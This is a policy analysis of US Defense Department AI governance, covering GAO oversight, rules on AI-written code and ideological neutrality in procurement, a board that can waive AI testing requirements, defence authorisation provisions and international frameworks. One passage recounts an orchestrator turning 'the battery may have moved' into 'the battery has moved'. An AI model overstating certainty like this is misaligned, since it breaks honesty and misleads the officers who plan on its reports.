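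A small central office can be reasonable. Under the department's plan, the CDAO provides guidance and policy, while the services and agencies, which know their own missions best, do most of the work. But three people can't write the guidance and also compare how ten organisations interpret the same tenet, let alone how 378 projects do.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter that sets out roles, responsibilities and how often it meets, and that the CDAO address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. A GAO representative confirmed that the Pentagon had implemented neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

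GAO can't order the Pentagon to do anything, but it can list a recommendation as open, check again and tell Congress. In 2022 it found that the department hadn't clearly defined who did what on AI, and in December 2023 it made three recommendations on the AI workforce. Recommendations on both subjects were still open in May 2026, so GAO has now suggested that Congress order the department to act. The Pentagon does act on some advice that is easier to follow. GAO accepted that the department met one earlier recommendation by including the principles of GAO's accountability framework in its 2023 AI strategy.

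Even if the Pentagon fully carries out both new recommendations, they will not set a pass mark for any planning tool. The charter would only establish who should discuss how many load plans may contain a serious error, and the council could meet every month without agreeing on a limit.

### Two rules that became specific

The Pentagon has meanwhile written firmer rules on two narrower subjects, computer code and the political neutrality of language models.

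The software instruction, "Accelerated Mission Software", took effect on 8 September 2026. It treats AI-written code as "unverified input", MeriTalk reports. Before a team adds this code to a product, someone must review it for security holes, safety problems, subtle bugs and licence violations, with the same or similar rigour as human-written code. A person must approve changes to critical functions, and the developers are responsible for the result as if they had written it themselves.

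Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. This record goes into a package of evidence and is similar to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. If a model turns out to generate faulty date calculations, the department can search for every program that contains code from that model.

An auditor could check most of this in a few days. For the flight-scheduling program in the port case, the auditor could pick fifty changes, ask which ones AI wrote, and look for a reviewer's name and comments beside each. The instruction is less specific about how good the review must be.

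The second rule began with principles at least as vague as "reliable". In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies on the president's behalf, told them to write these principles into their contracts. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent buyers three templates and said compliance was mandatory.

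The templates cover the whole purchase. The office that needs the model chooses what information the supplier must disclose, a standard text adds these requirements to the invitation to bid, and another goes into the contract. Suppliers may have to provide a way for users to report answers that seem to violate the principles. A supplier has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation, according to MeriTalk. The department treats the terms as material, meaning important enough that a breach can justify ending the contract. According to The Vanguard USA, OMB wants the terms to support termination for default if a supplier refuses to correct a violation.

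The deadline is exact, but two honest officials could disagree about what counts as a violation, such as whether a summary of a disputed election is neutral. The published accounts of the guidance mention no error rate above which a model fails. The deadline of fifteen business days also allows three weeks for a reply, so if the port staff sent a notice at the start of its 96-hour operation, the answer could arrive more than two weeks after the last ship. Pentagon organisations may adapt the wording to each purchase, so a buyer could presumably ask for a faster reply.

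"Truth-seeking" includes acknowledging uncertainty, so it covers more than politics. The orchestrator arguably broke that principle when it changed "the battery may have moved" to "the battery has moved". An officer whose contract contained the new terms could report the summary and start the 15-day clock.

However, the port staff might not have such a contract. OMB's memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for them where practicable. By law, these include systems for intelligence work and for the command and control of forces, so the port workflow almost certainly qualifies. The Vanguard USA could not establish how the Pentagon's guidance treats national security systems, and the clause may turn out to be most binding for office chatbots.

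The procedure is still worth copying. With illustrative numbers, a clause for planning software could read:

1. If a summary states a claim more firmly than its source does, and the change affects a course of action, any officer may report it through a button next to the text.
2. The integrator acknowledges the report within four hours and names the cause within five days.
3. If testers find more than two such changes in 200 hedged statements, the headquarters withholds that month's payment until the workflow passes again.
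4. Only the programme manager may waive a payment penalty, in writing and for one month at a time.

The clause answers all four questions, and it replaces an argument about truth with a count.

### Why these two and not planning?

Programmers have reviewed one another's code for decades, so the instruction could mostly extend an established practice to code written by AI. Planning staffs also review plans, but seldom against a written list of defects, and nobody has agreed how many defects make a plan unacceptable.

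Both rules also take effect at a point where someone can refuse to go ahead. Code has to pass a review before it enters a product, and a supplier has to sign a contract before it gets paid. An agent on GenAI.mil may never reach such a point, because its builder can share it with colleagues as soon as it seems to work. The department could add such a point to the sharing function, which might let anyone share an agent that drafts emails but block one that can book aircraft until a tester has signed off on it.

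Political demand got neutrality into contract language. Good measurement can't be the whole explanation, because neutrality is probably harder to measure than the accuracy of a load plan. A presidential order led to a government-wide memo with a deadline, and then to contract language, within 15 months. The Pentagon did issue guidance, though seven months after OMB's deadline for updating procurement policies. The promise that military AI will be "reliable" dates from February 2020, but no comparable department-wide clause for planning tools seems to exist.

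The neutrality clause may be easy to write because it is hard to enforce. A supplier can't test its model against an undefined criterion, and an official who dislikes the supplier could use the clause unfairly. A planning clause needs the count as well as the deadline.

### The board that can waive the rules

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy was one of three memos on AI, data and innovation that he issued on the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). GovCIO Media reports that the strategy's Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery.

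In a speech three days later, Hegseth described a "barrier removal SWAT team" in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. The team can also take delays to the deputy secretary. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes his list of obstacles, which includes barriers to data sharing, authority to operate, contracting, and test and evaluation. He said the department now treated them as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

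His main reason was that the department works in "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", while he expects a long race in military AI. This part of the argument is strong, because a commander whose staff is waiting for security approval of a useful tool bears a risk that does not appear in any test report. Somebody also has to be able to waive rules that don't fit a particular tool, such as a requirement for a rehearsal at sea when the tool only reads documents.

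The objection is that the board treats testing as one more delay. *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a law article, argues that the strategy presents oversight and speed as a zero-sum choice and turns governance from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". It seems right that the default has changed. Before January, a project had to explain why a test was unnecessary before skipping it, whereas now the people who want to keep the test may have to explain why it is worth the delay.

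The strategy also changed what "responsible AI" means. GAO reports that under the strategy, responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also makes a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. A buyer can easily check the first requirement by reading the supplier's terms (Anthropic's were the subject of this year's dispute). But a model without usage limits can still get the location of a missile battery wrong.

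The board's place in the organization also matters. Since August 2025, the CDAO has reported to the under secretary whose office runs the waiver team, instead of directly to the deputy secretary. One official is now responsible for both the people who oversee responsible AI and the people who can waive its requirements. This could help if that official wants to balance the two, because one person could settle disputes between them. It gives little protection if the official cares mostly about speed.

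A waiver does less damage if it is recorded. Suppose a new model is due in the port workflow, and the planners can't finish grading 300 plans in time. A careful waiver would name the requirement, the reason, the official who accepts the risk, a substitute check and an end date. It might let the staff use the new model for 45 days with one grader per plan instead of two, provided a transport officer recalculates the fuel by hand. The fielding authority should keep all waivers in one list, because three reasonable waivers, for the second grader, the night-time halt trials and the approval's expiry date, could together leave a workflow that nobody has properly tested.

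The board can't waive a statute passed by Congress. Federal law, for example, bars major weapon programmes from going into full production before operational testing is complete. That law protects tests of a new aircraft, but a planning workflow that a headquarters builds on an existing platform would be far too small to fall under it.

The boundary is less clear for computer security. A statute requires every agency to protect its information systems, while the Pentagon's own rules set most of the steps for approving a system. The board could waive one of those steps, but the department would still have to keep the system secure.

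### What Congress has put into law

The defence authorisation act is an annual law that sets policy for the armed forces and authorises their spending. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025, and several of its AI provisions are relevant to planning tools.

The most important provision created a team, led by the CDAO, to write a framework for assessing AI models across the department. The framework is due by June 2027 and is to include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use. The department is to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The provision covers models whether or not they are part of a weapon, so it avoids the difficulty with Directive 3000.09. For now, only the dates can be checked, because the team has not yet written the pass marks. How much the assessments cover will depend on what the department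 counts as a "major" system, which probably won't include agents that a captain built in an afternoon.

Other provisions require the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI suppliers and build them into its contracts. A senior committee is to study AI more advanced than today's and how the Pentagon should govern it. The Pentagon must also notify Congress when it waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon. Notification makes the waiver known outside the Pentagon but doesn't prevent it. The same rule would be useful for the Barrier Removal Board.

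The act's most specific rule requires the department to keep AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, off its systems, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counter-intelligence. A network administrator can search for the software and report whether it is there. The rule does fairly well on all four questions, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether an approved model writes good plans.

The House armed services committee's draft for 2027 would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, while the Senate committee's draft would set requirements for equipment and records. If a final act combined the two, the strike agent's developers would have to record why it proposed each of the twelve sites, and a tester could check whether they did.

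Committee drafts are not binding. Both chambers have to agree on one text, and negotiators often drop a provision or turn a requirement into a request for a report. Negotiators face some pressure to keep the AI rules. In September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they were concerned agencies had put speed and "experimentation" ahead of governance. Reed has also called for clearer guardrails in law. The White House wants faster adoption, and a president can veto the act, although presidents rarely do.

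### NATO, REAIM and the United Nations

Of the international bodies, NATO has the best system for getting countries to adopt common standards. Through standardisation agreements, allies accept detailed technical rules, such as those for fuel couplings and map symbols, and apply them at home, sometimes with reservations. In 2023, NATO's review board for data and AI began work on a certification standard. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO aims to have an alliance-wide network for testing AI.

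A certificate could contain the kind of criteria a planning staff needs, but NATO does not seem to have published any for planning tools. This matters because NATO's command for operations bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. An ally that wants to know how accurate the system's summaries must be will have to check the contract, which it may not be allowed to see.

REAIM is a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain that began in The Hague in 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating states endorsed a list of principles, but the United States and China did not. The text affirms human responsibility and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. It also encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security allows.

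That last item comes closest to being checkable, since anyone can see whether a government has published its arrangements. Britain could cite JSP 936. But the national security exception is broad, and a state could publish a full description of arrangements that are badly understaffed.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI beyond autonomous weapons in December 2024. It affirmed that international law applies to such systems throughout their life cycle and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. Another resolution a year later arranged three days of informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. Both resolutions cover decision support, but their specific duties fall on diplomats and UN officials, who must hold meetings and write reports. A separate UN group has spent years drafting possible rules on autonomous weapons, but most of the port workflow would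 fall outside them.

None of these texts specifies what a tester should measure in a planning agent. The binding international rules are older and don't mention AI. Under the law of war, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. That duty applies to the twelve-site list whether an officer or an agent wrote it. Lawyers can judge whether planners met the duty in a particular attack, but usually only afterward.

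### Military exemptions in civilian rules

Some civilian AI rules are much more exact, but most do not apply to the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI does not cover national defence. In the United States, federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt. For that reason, GAO could review inventories from only 11 of the 12 agencies in its study of generative AI.

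These exemptions exist for sound reasons. A public list of AI projects would show an enemy where to look for weaknesses, and EU treaties leave national security to the member states. But the exemptions produce odd results. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias. If software identifies someone remotely by their face, at least two competent people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The Act imposes neither requirement on an army that uses AI to choose a building to bomb.

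An exemption for the army doesn't always cover its suppliers. A company that sells the army a language model and also sells it to European businesses still has to document the model and, if it is among the most capable, assess serious risks. A military buyer can ask for those documents in the contract. They could save the headquarters' testers some work on the model's known weaknesses, though they won't show whether it can plan an airlift.
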